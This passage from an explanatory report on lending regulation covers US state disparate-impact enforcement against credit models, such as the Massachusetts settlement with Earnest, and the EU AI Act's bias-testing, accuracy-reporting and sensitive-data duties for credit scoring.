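Most of the pressure on lenders outside the mortgage market now comes from state law. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal in the state, and Maryland amended its fair-housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects.

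In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The complaint about Upstart's education data was similar. Massachusetts also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. It alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects, and the settlement requires Earnest to do so. A fixed refusal rule like Earnest's would probably not count as a "model" under the 2026 federal guidance, even at a large bank, so a validator who checked only the model would miss it.

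New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule covering lending in December 2025. Romero (2026) reported on September 4, in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, that the association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The argument is strongest against a remedy such as a lower cut-off for one race, which federal law forbids. It is weaker where a lender can drop an input that adds little accuracy and apply the new model to everyone. Winning would help mortgage lenders less than other lenders, because they would still face the same kind of claim under the Fair Housing Act.

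### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists judging a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score as a high-risk use of AI. Fraud detection is exempt, so a model like the one Sudjianto and Liu tested on card transactions would not be on the list. The duties for the listed uses were to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027.

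Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both the provider and the user. These are the provisions that bear on splitting errors:

| Provision | Duty | Split it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, bias | Examine the data for bias likely to harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination, and act to reduce it | Protected groups |
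| Article 10, representativeness | Use data that suit the people the system will score and the places where it will operate | Applicant groups, region |
| Article 13 | Tell users how accurate the system is and, when appropriate, how it performs for specific groups | Groups of applicants |
| Annex IV | Record accuracy for specific groups in the technical file, along with overall accuracy | Groups of applicants |
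| Article 27 | Before first use, the lender assesses which groups the system will affect and what harm they risk | Groups of applicants |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act singles out systems whose outputs influence their own future data. Lending is an obvious case, and Blattner and Nelson warned about the same feedback loop.

The act sets no minimum AUC or maximum gap between groups, and it doesn't specify which measure to use. A provider could report only separate AUCs for men and women and leave out calibration. The phrase "when appropriate" also lets a provider argue that a split is unnecessary. Since the act concerns people, it doesn't call for splits by loan type or loan-to-value band.

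The duties apply to a system already in use when they start only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank could keep using an old model for years without meeting them. A plain logistic-regression scorecard can be as wrong about a group as a neural network, but it is unclear whether it counts as AI, because guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025 exclude some traditional uses of regression from the definition.

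### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data-protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnic origin, religion, health and other "special categories". The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. The provider must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. It must also secure the data, limit who sees it, keep it from other companies, and delete it once the bias is corrected.

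The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments extend it to organisations that use such systems and, under certain conditions, to other AI systems. A bank that buys its score from a vendor can therefore check the score on its own customers, which matters because the vendor doesn't see which of them repay.

Age and sex are not special categories, and a lender usually knows both, so European lenders can already compare error rates for men and women, or for borrowers under 30 and over 60, without the exception. Comparing error rates by ethnic origin is much harder. The exception permits a lender to use data on ethnic origin, but the lender still has to obtain them, and the American method of estimating race from surname and address needs census figures on race that countries such as France and Germany do not collect. American lenders have good tools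 for estimating race, and mortgage lenders also have applicants' own answers, but federal rules now give them less reason to use either than before.

### Fitting the AI Act to bank model validation

European banks already validate their models under banking law, and the AI Act allows them to meet some of its management and record-keeping duties through their existing procedures. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, compared the two sets of rules and reported no significant contradictions in November 2025. It considered the AI Act complementary to banking law and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though banks would have to do some work to combine the two.

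A bank can reuse much of its capital validation procedure for the AI Act, since the same validators can use the same loans and much of the same code. But the tests have different purposes. The European Central Bank's one-sided test for capital models doesn't flag default forecasts that are too high, which are the ones that lead to wrongful refusals. For the AI Act, the bank will also need to check for forecasts that are too high, and to test groups of people as well as rating grades.
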